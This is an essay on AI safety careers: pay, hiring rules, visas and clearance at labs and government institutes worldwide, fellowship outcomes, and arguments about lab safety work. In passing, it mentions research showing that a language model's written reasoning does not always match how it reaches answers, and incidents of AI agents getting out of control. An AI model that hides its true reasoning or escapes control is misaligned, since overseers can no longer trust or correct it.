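One participant in an online discussion of AI safety salaries claimed that $150,000 a year could pay three top professors from Eastern European universities to work full-time, at $50,000 each, and that they would be happy about it. By comparison, the MATS stipend of $5,000 a month comes to $60,000 a year, before housing and travel.

The claim is plausible if the alternative is an ordinary university salary. Poland's science ministry set the minimum pay for a full professor at a public university at 9,370 zloty a month for 2024, or about $28,000 a year. Polish employers pay social contributions of around 20% on top of salary, so $50,000 would cover a salary of about $42,000, which is about 50% more than the minimum. However, many professors earn more than the minimum, and a professor who took the money might have to give up a permanent post for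 a grant of one or two years.

It is much less plausible for someone an AI company would hire. The average advertised pay for remote jobs that unitedideas lists as open to people anywhere is $198,000. Few such jobs exist, and many of them may exclude Poland in practice, but a professor who could get one would give up about three-quarters of that pay by working for $50,000 instead. Three professors at $50,000 each would cost less than one person at that average.

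Another participant replied that any top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to do AI safety research would get it immediately, and that such people weren't applying. That is too confident, given how many applications funders leave waiting, but low salaries can't solve the problem of top professors not applying. Someone has to find these professors, interest them in the subject and judge their plans. A professor of statistics may also need months to learn which safety problems are worth working on.

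If professors could then work without much supervision, they would help with the field's most serious shortage. They could also supervise students, so three of them might be worth far more than $150,000. Three recent graduates at the same price would save money but take up senior researchers' time elsewhere.

### Does closeness justify the cost?

One commenter on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of…*, a post about where effective altruists should live, argued for moving to the main city of one's field, which for AI safety meant Berkeley or London. The commenter reasoned that people can save at most what they spend, while moving to the right city might let them earn or achieve ten times as much. The tenfold gain was part of what the commenter called a toy model, and nobody seems to have measured the actual gain.

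At the average Bay Area salary of $243,000, a researcher in Berkeley costs a donor almost five times as much as a professor in Kraków at $50,000, and would have to do almost five times as much useful work for the money to go equally far. Being in Berkeley could make that much difference to a beginner who, without good colleagues, would spend two years on an unimportant question, but probably not to a researcher who already works well alone.

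Many suitable people can't move, which is a stronger argument for dispersal than cost while donors have more money than they can easily spend. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that mid-career professionals often have an established life in one city and can't leave as easily as recent graduates can. Employers say they lack experienced managers and operations staff, but some exclude many such people by requiring them to relocate. Much of that work doesn't obviously require living near a frontier lab.

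Policy work also needs people in more countries, since someone who has worked in Kenya's government will understand it better than an analyst in Washington. Yet one reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few positions open to applicants worldwide were technical. If American, British, European or Chinese governments make most of the important decisions, the field can do without specialists on most other countries. But if many countries have to agree on limits for AI or enforce them, the field will need people who know how each government works.

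Concentration may also make people think too much alike. Transformer, which Coefficient mainly funds, describes funders, researchers and lab staff who work in the same few buildings and are often friends or partners. Its example is the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

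The complaint is credible, but location probably explains only part of it. A group in Kraków that took money from the same funder and read the same forum could easily choose the same topics. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, so people inside the cluster can change their minds. More funders and more contact with university researchers outside the field would probably encourage independent thinking more than new offices alone.

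### Why people don't move somewhere cheaper together

People have long complained about Berkeley but stayed. *The rationalist community's location problem* attributes this to the difficulty of getting several hundred people to move together when they have jobs there and can't agree on a better place. Suggestions included London, Prague, a private island, and the places people came from.

Suppose 500 people in Berkeley each value every colleague nearby at $100 a year, and each could save $30,000 a year by living in a cheaper city. The first person to leave would save $30,000 but lose contact with colleagues worth about $50,000 a year to them, so they stay. If all 500 moved together, each would be $30,000 a year better off. A smaller group would gain only if it had more than about 200 members. All 500 could therefore stay in Berkeley even though they would be better off moving together.

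A researcher gains less from a 400th nearby colleague than from a 20th, because nobody can work closely with 400 people. Much smaller groups could therefore work outside Berkeley, especially if their members travelled there a few times a year. The minimum size is unknown, but it matters more than housing prices to the argument about spreading jobs across more cities.

New centres can also start with people who live outside Berkeley and London. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes local offices for independent researchers, academics, promising students and remote staff, including whole teams from organisations based elsewhere. Remote employees would have colleagues to talk to, and local employers could watch newcomers work before hiring them. But an office of beginners would have nobody to supervise them, so the best places to try this are cities where at least a few experienced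 researchers already live and want to stay.

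## What jobs exist outside the United States, and who can get them?

Britain probably has the largest AI safety job market outside the United States. It has a well-funded government institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London. Most other countries have a small government body, a few university groups and perhaps one or two non-profits. Failure First's directory lists at most 56 organisations in the 14 countries it covers besides the United States and Britain, or about four per country. Even that is too high, because the directory includes duplicates and general think tanks.

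### The British government

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models before companies release them and looks for ways to make them safer. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, and a budget of £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports only about 100 employees in total and £360 million in funding, which probably includes money from before 2025. The equivalent American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the British institute's budget.

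In its October 2026 budget, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spreads this over three years and spends half on staff who each cost £150,000 a year, including pensions and taxes, it could employ about 130 more people, enough to roughly double its technical staff.

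The AI Security Institute published its whole pay scale for technical jobs in its *Research Engineer* advertisement, which closed on 21 June 2026. The engineer would help study AI's effects on society, for example by running experiments in which people and AI systems talk to each other. The pension figures in the table are based on the institute's contribution of 28.97% of base salary. Base salary makes up only half to three-fifths of pay, and a technical allowance makes up the rest.

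| Level | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

Only senior leaders at the institute can earn more than £145,000, or about $195,000. The Indian Express reports that recruiting is hard, and that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". People who see the job that way may leave after a few years. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has already left and now leads Resolution.

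The pay limit looks more like a decision about what civil servants may earn than the result of a lack of money. If 100 technical staff earned £105,000 on average, their salaries would cost £10.5 million a year, about a sixth of the budget. Computing, testing, grants and other staff use up the rest, but the extra £120 million could pay for large raises. An employer with such a limit can be short of people even when it has unspent money, because it can't use the money to outbid other employers.

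Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. For example, Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, is American. For other posts, candidates must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in Britain, or EU settled status. A Kenyan, Nigerian or Indian policy analyst can therefore meet the rules, but a Brazilian or Indonesian who has never lived in Britain normally can't. The institute mentions visa sponsorship only for technical posts, so the Kenyan analyst may still need another way to get permission to work.

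Security checks make both kinds of job harder to get from abroad. The societal impacts post required a criminal record check and basic clearance, and the institute strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level up usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. An engineer applying from São Paulo can legally get the job, but the institute will prefer an equally good finalist who already lives in Bristol.

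The institute expects applicants for technical posts to do one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. It asked candidates for the societal impacts job to know Python and machine learning but set no minimum years of experience, which helps people who learned outside a well-known company. Successful candidates can work in London or, where possible, from government offices in six other British cities, but can work remotely from abroad only occasionally.

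People who stay abroad may still get funding from the AI Security Institute. The institute says it is putting more than £15 million into grants to speed up research globally, and that funding for its Alignment Project, which it runs with outside partners, had reached £27 million by February 2026. A professor in Warsaw or Nairobi can apply for this funding without going through the visa process or the security check.

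Other public employers in Britain pay less or are only just starting. In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent research engineering job at £45,505 to £51,241 a year. Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a security clearance, so few people who had moved to Britain in the last ten years could apply. The institute also advertised a fixed-term post at the same pay until 6 September 2026, to protect power, water and similar systems from cyberattacks. That work is more security research than AI safety, but it needs many of the same people.

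The October budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents get out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million. AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) that security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put governments under pressure to act. Both bodies should create jobs for people who can investigate hacked systems or detect pathogens, but probably few for the recent graduates whom most fellowships train.

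### Companies and non-profits in London

Google DeepMind is the largest AI lab in Britain, with around 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. McAleese counted only 30 technical safety staff in the whole company in 2025.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind was hiring engineers in London for the team that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from future AI systems. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required a degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and experience with research teams. It listed previous safety research only as an advantage. *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026), for another London job that month, required three years' experience building technical products. A good engineer from a bank or a software company could meet these minimums,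 but someone who had just finished a fellowship after university would not have enough experience.

Neither London advertisement included a salary. California requires employers to publish pay ranges, and Google DeepMind offered $174,000 to $253,000, a bonus of around 15% and shares for the same alignment job in San Francisco, Mountain View or New York. City AM, citing the pay website Levels.fyi, says senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can work towards packages of well over £1 million. That figure includes shares and applies to very senior people, so it is a poor guide to pay for a job that calls for three years' experience.

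In 2026, Anthropic offered alignment researchers and engineers in London £260,000 to £370,000, according to Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. At the exchange rate The Indian Express used in May, that is about $350,000 to $498,000, almost exactly what Anthropic advertises for alignment researchers in general. A researcher can apparently move from San Francisco to London within Anthropic without a pay cut, but leaving Anthropic's London office for the AI Security Institute, also in London, means a cut of at least 44%.

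OpenAI's chief research officer wants London to be the company's largest research centre outside the United States, and in February he promised pay there that would be very competitive with Google DeepMind's. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London at the time. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each had around 200 London employees across all roles and planned offices for 500 and 800 people respectively, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* (2026).

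If both companies fill their new offices, they will hire about 900 more people in London. Most will work in sales, engineering and other jobs unrelated to safety. Glass.ai found that 3.4% of staff at four AI companies worked full-time on safety. At that rate, about 30 of the 900 would do so. The number could be twice that, since OpenAI says its London staff will do some of the company's work on safe models. Even 60 jobs would be few compared with the number of people who finish fellowships each year.

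Foreign candidates face fewer legal obstacles in London than in San Francisco. A licensed British employer can sponsor a Skilled Worker visa at any time of year, without a lottery. Since July 2025, the job must generally pay at least £41,700, or the usual rate for the occupation if that is higher. Any of the lab salaries above would qualify easily. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it can't successfully sponsor every role and every candidate. It also expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, which rules out working from another continent.

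British ministers have promised to speed up visas for AI specialists and reimburse their visa fees, but City AM reports that visa applications from overseas technology workers had fallen by 11% in one quarter.

Beginners can also enter the field through smaller organisations. Several training programmes and research groups share an office at the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started in London. MATS and Pivotal run fellowships in the city. As in Berkeley, a beginner in London can meet people from half a dozen employers without moving again, though London has far fewer employers.

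### The European Union

The European AI Office in Brussels, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for the most capable AI models. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. That number includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so the office has fewer technical staff than the British institute.

Its technology specialists mostly work as contract agents, the Commission's term for staff on fixed-term contracts. Contract agents must normally be citizens of an EU country and know two EU languages. This normally excludes British engineers at Google DeepMind, as well as engineers in Lagos or Buenos Aires, unless they also have an EU passport.

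The EU's pay scale for contract agents with a degree started at a little over €4,000 a month in 2025, or roughly €50,000 a year. Staff who move to Brussels from another country usually get a 16% expatriation allowance, and they pay an EU tax that is generally lower than Belgian income tax. Anthropic's lowest London salary is still several times as high. The Office's pay compares better with pay at European universities and ministries, where it seems more likely to find staff.

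The citizenship rule applies to the Commission's employees but not to contractors who do technical work for it. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of help assessing the risks of AI models. A company or non-profit that wins part of such a contract can hire anyone national immigration law allows. An organisation such as SaferAI in Paris, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, could do this work.

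SaferAI recruits partly through personal recommendations. It approaches people it would like to hire and, if they don't want the job, asks them to suggest others. This has worked well, and it makes sense for a small organisation that needs a specialist in risk modelling, but a specialist in Dakar will benefit only if someone in that chain of contacts has heard of her.

France also has a government institute, INESIA, formed in January 2025 from existing public bodies, including the country's cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Unlike its British counterpart, INESIA is not a separate employer, so people who want to do its research have to apply to the member bodies. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris does research, teaching and policy work. A technical researcher who leaves one of these groups has few other options in Paris and may find it easier to move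 to London, although since Brexit most French citizens also need a visa to work there.

### Canada

Canada's government has spent far less on AI safety than Britain's. In November 2024 it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. The Canadian institute funds projects through CIFAR, a research charity, and works with the government's National Research Council, so much of the research takes place elsewhere. A researcher is more likely to work on a university project the institute funds than to join its staff.

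The universities are a better reason to go to Canada. Mila in Montreal, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes more than 140 professors and over a thousand students and researchers, most of whom study areas of AI other than safety. In June 2025 Bengio also started LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of their own. It began with about 15 people and $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Its jobs are in Montreal and depend on some of the same donors as jobs in Berkeley.

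Canada also offers foreigners a fairly predictable way into the job market. A student from Ghana could do a master's degree with a Mila professor. Graduates can usually then work in Canada for up to three years on an open permit, without an employer's sponsorship. This route is slower than a fellowship and tuition can be expensive, but it gives the student about two years with an experienced supervisor, which most fellowships can't.

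### Asia and the Pacific

The Indian Express lists Australia, China, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries that have formed institutes similar to the British one, and South Korea has one too. Despite their similar names, some employ researchers while others mostly connect people who already have jobs. The table shows the form each government chose.

| Country | Start | Form | Where the research jobs are |
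|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Small office inside a public technology agency, working with many ministries | Mainly at partner institutes and companies |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Centre at Nanyang Technological University | At the university |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Centre inside ETRI, a state research institute | At the centre itself |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Hub with a network of universities | At the universities |
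| China | February 2025 | Association of existing laboratories and institutes | At the members |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Office inside the industry department | At the office and its research partners |

South Korea's institute is the closest to the British model, since it belongs to a large research organisation and hires its own researchers, but it planned for only about 30 staff when it opened. Singapore's also has researchers, and it is probably the easiest of the six for an English-speaking foreigner to join because it belongs to an international university. The Japanese and Chinese bodies mainly coordinate. In India, a researcher would normally look for a post on a government-funded university project, which tends to end when the project does.

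Australia's government budgeted about A$30 million for its AI safety institute, which opened in 2026. The civil service normally hires only citizens, although agency heads can make exceptions. A New Zealander or an Indian with permanent residence in Australia could therefore be at a disadvantage for a government job but not for one at a partner university.

China has more technical researchers than any other country in this group, but most of the jobs are hard for foreigners to get. Most require fluent Chinese, and a foreigner needs a work permit tied to a particular employer. Shanghai AI Laboratory does safety research alongside capabilities research. Concordia AI in Beijing advises companies and governments and publishes reports on Chinese safety work. Chinese researchers will probably find more openings in safety teams at universities and companies than in organisations that call themselves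 AI safety groups.

### Africa and Latin America

In Africa and Latin America, training programmes are easier to find than permanent jobs. The ILINA Program in Nairobi offers Africans fellowships to study catastrophic risks, including those from AI. AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town runs courses and gives local researchers a place to work. In Brazil, Condor Camp has introduced talented students to these risks. In Argentina, the AISAR scholarship programme has paid students to do AI safety research under a mentor.

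At least some researchers can do well without moving abroad. Iván Arcuschin of the University of Buenos Aires, who helped to start AISAR, led a 2025 paper showing that the reasoning a language model writes down doesn't always match how it reaches its answer. Two of his co-authors, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind in London. However, Arcuschin had a doctorate and experienced collaborators, which most students in these programmes lack.

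It is harder to say what usually happens to participants. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek doubts that most fellowships do as well and sees reasons why short and remote programmes might do worse. Regional programmes have a further disadvantage, because a graduate in Cape Town who wants a technical safety job has almost no local employers to apply to. A programme there may place only a third of its graduates even if its teaching is good. Programmes could help donors distinguish weak teaching from a lack of local jobs by publishing how many graduates had to move abroad, work remotely, or gave up looking.

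### One engineer, five employers and a remote job

Of these employers, only Google DeepMind asks for exactly three years' experience. The others set pay by seniority, so a research engineer with three years' experience who wants to work on AI safety or security would probably be paid in the lower half of each range. The dollar figures for British jobs use the May 2026 exchange rate. The remote-work figure is the average that unitedideas found for all AI jobs open to people anywhere.

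| Employer | Place | Advertised yearly pay | In dollars | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | London | £260,000–£370,000 | $350,000–$498,000 | Visa sponsorship for most candidates |
| Google DeepMind | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York | $174,000–$253,000, plus bonus and shares | $174,000–$253,000 | Permission to work in the US |
| AI Security Institute | London or six other British cities | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 | Almost any nationality; British residence helps |
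| AI Office | Brussels | from about €50,000, plus allowances | about $60,000 | EU citizenship |
| Alan Turing Institute | London | £45,505–£51,241 | $61,000–$69,000 | Eligibility for Developed Vetting |
| Various AI companies | Remote | average $198,000 | $198,000 | Depends on the employer |

Salaries differ much more between employers in London than between London and the United States. Anthropic's top salary there is eight times the lowest one at the Alan Turing Institute, so an engineer can't learn much about a particular offer from a country's average salary. The highest-paid jobs also have some of the loosest nationality rules, probably because a company that pays an engineer £300,000 won't mind spending a few thousand more on a visa, and because governments restrict who they hire to protect secrets.

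The number of local employers also matters. An engineer who dislikes her job in London after a year can apply to three frontier labs, the AI Security Institute and several smaller groups without moving. In Brussels she would have the AI Office and a few policy organisations, but she would have to leave the city for most technical work. The Bay Area would give her the most choice, but a foreigner there may need a new employer to sponsor her visa before she can switch jobs. A lower-paid job in London could therefore be less risky than a higher-paid one in a city with only one suitable employer.

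### Do the rules exclude most of the world?

A reader of Zurek's review complained that most jobs shut out people from the global majority (Africa, Asia and Latin America) and that the few positions open worldwide were technical. The published rules support the second point well, since the AI Security Institute's open nationality rule covers only technical posts and most policy jobs are each tied to a particular capital city.

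The rules support the broader claim less well. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute sponsor visas for technical staff. MATS and OpenAI's fellowship have been open to people outside the United States, some working remotely, and the Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from anyone. An Indonesian machine-learning engineer can apply to all of these and has far more options than an Indonesian expert on trade law.

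This list is selective because large employers with clear rules are easier to check than small non-profits that write "must be able to work in the US" at the bottom of a job advertisement. A count of all fellowships would be better evidence, but it would have to separate programmes that bar some nationalities from those that require people to come to Berkeley and arrange their own visas. The second group excludes many people without mentioning any country.

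Formal eligibility also matters less than it seems to, because employers choose among hundreds of eligible people. They may prefer candidates who can pass a British counter-terrorist check, or whom someone in the field can vouch for, which is easier to arrange in London than in Jakarta. Britain's High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of certain foreign universities come without a job offer, but when the government introduced it in 2022, the list included no university in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. A recent Stanford graduate could fly to London and look for safety work in person, while a graduate of the University of Nairobi or an Indian Institute of Technology had to convince an employer from home.

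Remote work removes the visa problem but creates others, such as time differences. Someone in Manila is asleep for most of the working day in California, and a junior researcher who has to wait until the next morning for every answer will learn slowly. Senior researchers, whom employers say they lack, need less help, so remote jobs suit them better than they suit the graduates who have the most trouble getting a visa.

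Employers may also reject people from these regions more often than equally good applicants elsewhere, but we can't tell from eligibility rules whether they do. MATS is best placed to find out, since it gives large numbers of applicants similar tests and records how mentors rank them. If it compared applicants with the same test results in the United States, Europe, India and Africa, it could see whether those outside rich countries were less likely to get a place, and at which stage the gap appeared. A gap at the mentor stage would suggest that contacts or prejudice were the cause, while a gap after the offer would suggest visa problems.

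## Where do people go if they do not get a safety job?

Hiring someone for AI safety keeps them out of capabilities research only if they would otherwise have done it. If ten of every 100 people whom safety organisations reject go on to build more powerful models, hiring all 100 would keep ten out of capabilities research and divert the other 90 from different work. Any case for labour hoarding (hiring people partly so that capabilities teams can't) therefore depends on how large that share is.

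People who don't get a job at a safety organisation may join a capabilities team. Some may do safety work at a frontier lab, which some critics regard as a contribution to capabilities. Others may take unrelated work, such as a software job at a bank, or continue safety research unpaid or on a grant that lasts a few months. Published figures often combine several of these outcomes.

### What former fellows do

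The best-known career figure comes from MATS, which says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security. The figure appears in *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a 2025 recruitment post, along with a figure of 10% for alumni who had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS counted these alumni itself and doesn't say in the post how many it traced or which jobs it counted. The later *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives "about 80%" for alumni in general. By then, 446 fellows had gone through the programme.

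In an older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 people from the first four programmes described their work in 2024. 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these make up 78%, close to the later 80%. If MATS also counted independent researchers in the later figure, more than a third of the alumni "working on AI safety" may have had no employer in the field.

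Independent research can be a good choice or a last resort. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had a university job working on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

The 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't answer. The share of all alumni working in safety could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

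In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Two more did so in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. According to the descriptions it reproduces, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of a model's training, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third worked with "AI safety-boosting startups", which does not sound much like capabilities research.

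A newer figure is much higher. A commenter from MATS wrote under the March 2026 post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% work in safety, about 10% work in capabilities. MATS doesn't seem to have published the underlying data, but the ratio deserves more trust than the 1.4% figure because MATS has no reason to exaggerate how many of its fellows go into capabilities.

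Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looks beyond MATS, at the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships. It also finds 80% working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay produced the number quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of which jobs counted, and warns readers to treat it as a rough guide. He could find only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of the total. Someone who has gone back to banking may well leave it out. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of those he found, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. Some of them may be lawyers or policy staff, so the share doing capabilities research could be lower.

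The most useful evidence on what people do when they don't get the job they wanted comes from a very small group. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who continued their research for some months after the main programme. Most wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and had done so by December 2024. A third were doing independent research, 22% were working on a doctorate, 17% had found no job, and 6% were at technical safety organisations. These percentages fit a group of 18, so 6% would be one person. Even so, labs might plausibly have hired these people, and few of them seem to have turned to capabilities work in those first months.

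MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, but the results in *Where do MATS alumni go?* don't clearly answer the question. For one cohort, the table puts 94% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the same jobs are counted in both columns or one column is wrong. MATS treats the survey as an upper limit on the programme's success because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply.

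### What rejected applicants do

These figures don't directly apply to rejected applicants. MATS picks people who seem able and committed, then gives them skills, contacts and a mentor who can recommend them. Someone it turns away has had none of that help and may be less interested in safety to begin with. These differences could make a capabilities job more likely for a good engineer, but less likely for a student who isn't yet good enough for safety or capabilities work.

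No organisation seems to have published a follow-up of the people it rejected. The nearest substitute is data on repeat applications, which leaves out anyone who didn't reapply. Of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, 26% had applied before and were evidently still interested, but MATS didn't ask which cohort had rejected them.

Research on medical careers shows how such a follow-up could work. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research training at the US National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who attended with similar applicants who had passed a first screening but weren't selected. Those who attended were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job. The selectors may have noticed qualities that don't appear in the records, so the training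 may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that a field can lose capable people by rejecting them.

Applicants who do not get an AI safety job have widely varying alternatives, depending on their background. The experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. A lawyer who can't get into AI safety will most likely remain a lawyer, while a recent graduate may start a doctorate or take an ordinary software job.

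Capabilities research is a realistic alternative mainly for people with strong machine-learning or engineering skills. Safety organisations are trying to hire many of these people, which suggests that they make up a minority of rejected applicants. But a safety organisation may reject an excellent programmer because she needs guidance in choosing research questions or seems uninterested in the risks, and neither would necessarily deter a capabilities team. Such applicants matter most for labour hoarding, and nobody knows how many there are.

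### How much more do the labs pay?

Advertised salaries for experienced technical staff vary more by type of employer than one might expect from the usual contrast between poor non-profits and rich companies.

| Employer | Kind of employer | Advertised yearly pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Safety non-profit | up to $503,000 | No |
| AI Security Institute | Government | $87,000–$195,000 | No |
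| Anthropic, alignment | Frontier lab | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment | Frontier lab | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, safety (US) | Frontier lab | $174,000–$253,000, plus bonus | Yes |

METR is unusually well funded, and $503,000 is the top of its range, so other non-profits may offer much less. All three labs' ranges are for safety jobs, so a researcher can earn a lab salary without doing capabilities research. A lab also has a reason to pay safety and capabilities engineers of similar seniority similar amounts, since paying safety staff less would push them towards its capabilities teams. The pay gap therefore seems to be mainly between the labs and other employers.

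Shares widen that gap greatly. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it has since listed at $1.5 trillion. Even allowing for newly issued shares, $100,000 of Anthropic shares from early 2025 would probably have been worth well over $1 million at the listing. People joining now cannot count on a similar rise, but non-profits have no shares to offer.

Many researchers will still accept somewhat lower pay for work they prefer. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. If a safety job had the same appeal, a non-profit could compete with a $500,000 salary by paying $400,000, but it would have much more trouble competing with the shares offered alongside that salary.

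The pay offers that make headlines are almost no guide to what a recent graduate could earn after a fellowship turns them down. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, which is $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the top advertised salary at Anthropic. He had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Companies make offers like that to known people whom their rivals also want.

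Industry demand is also concentrated on a few people. Schneier and Sanders describe a model, built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A safety organisation that tries to hire one of these highly cited researchers is competing with capabilities teams. For most junior applicants, its main competitors are probably universities and ordinary software companies.

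### Moves in both directions

Some people have left AI safety for capabilities work by choice. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from Epoch AI, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Its stated goal is to automate all work. This angered people who had seen Epoch's research as a contribution to safety. TechCrunch reported later that year that Mechanize was offering software engineers $500,000, about as much as the best-paid safety jobs in the table pay.

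The founders of Mechanize already had good jobs, and Erdil and Barnett had publicly questioned common arguments about AI risk, so a better-paid safety post might not have kept them. Their case shows that funding someone's research on AI trends doesn't commit them to a view of what should happen next, which is a separate problem from a shortage of jobs.

People also move into safety from other AI work. Yoshua Bengio spent decades on the methods behind modern AI before he turned to safety and founded LawZero. These moves are not always permanent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company.

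The largest moves may have happened much earlier. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people worried about AI risk, and that such efforts have therefore probably done more harm than good. The post's author, who funds this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, replied that the same efforts also produced the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. Without them, she thought, powerful AI would have arrived only a little later, and the world would have been less prepared. She also expects any further acceleration to be small now that so many others are interested in AI. This seems right, because one more capabilities researcher at a company with thousands of employees matters less than a founder did when there were hardly any such companies. Whether the early efforts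 were worth it is still unsettled, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without them.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause is a promise in an employment contract not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used such clauses for some of its London staff, lasting six months for some and up to a year for others, and that it kept paying their salaries during that time. Google said that it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

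The effect of a non-compete clause depends on where someone works. An English court will enforce one only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. California law makes nearly all such clauses void. An engineer at Google in Mountain View can resign on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday, as long as he takes no trade secrets. A colleague in London may have to wait until the following year.

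These clauses also delay safety work. Anthropic competes with Google DeepMind, so a London researcher who moves between their alignment teams could face the same wait as someone who trains new models. Whether a clause also covers a move to a non-profit or the AI Security Institute depends on how the contract defines a competitor. A charity that wants to hire a senior researcher from Google DeepMind should check this before planning a project that depends on her.

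The payments help Google because the field moves fast, and after a year much of what a researcher knows about unreleased models will be out of date. But she can return to the same kind of work as soon as the year is over, and Google can hire a replacement in the meantime. Junior applicants who have never worked at a lab aren't affected.

### Do safety jobs at frontier labs advance capabilities?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, thinks that even safety researchers should stay away from the labs. His first reason, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), is that he doubts the work can succeed. Engineers keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the outside world, and he believes safety researchers can't keep up with the ways such systems might interact.

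Meanwhile, he argues that their work helps the company. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model also make it easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A manager can order a safety researcher to work on something else, and long hours among well-paid colleagues can distort anyone's judgement. A visible safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians and customers, whether or not it makes the models safer.

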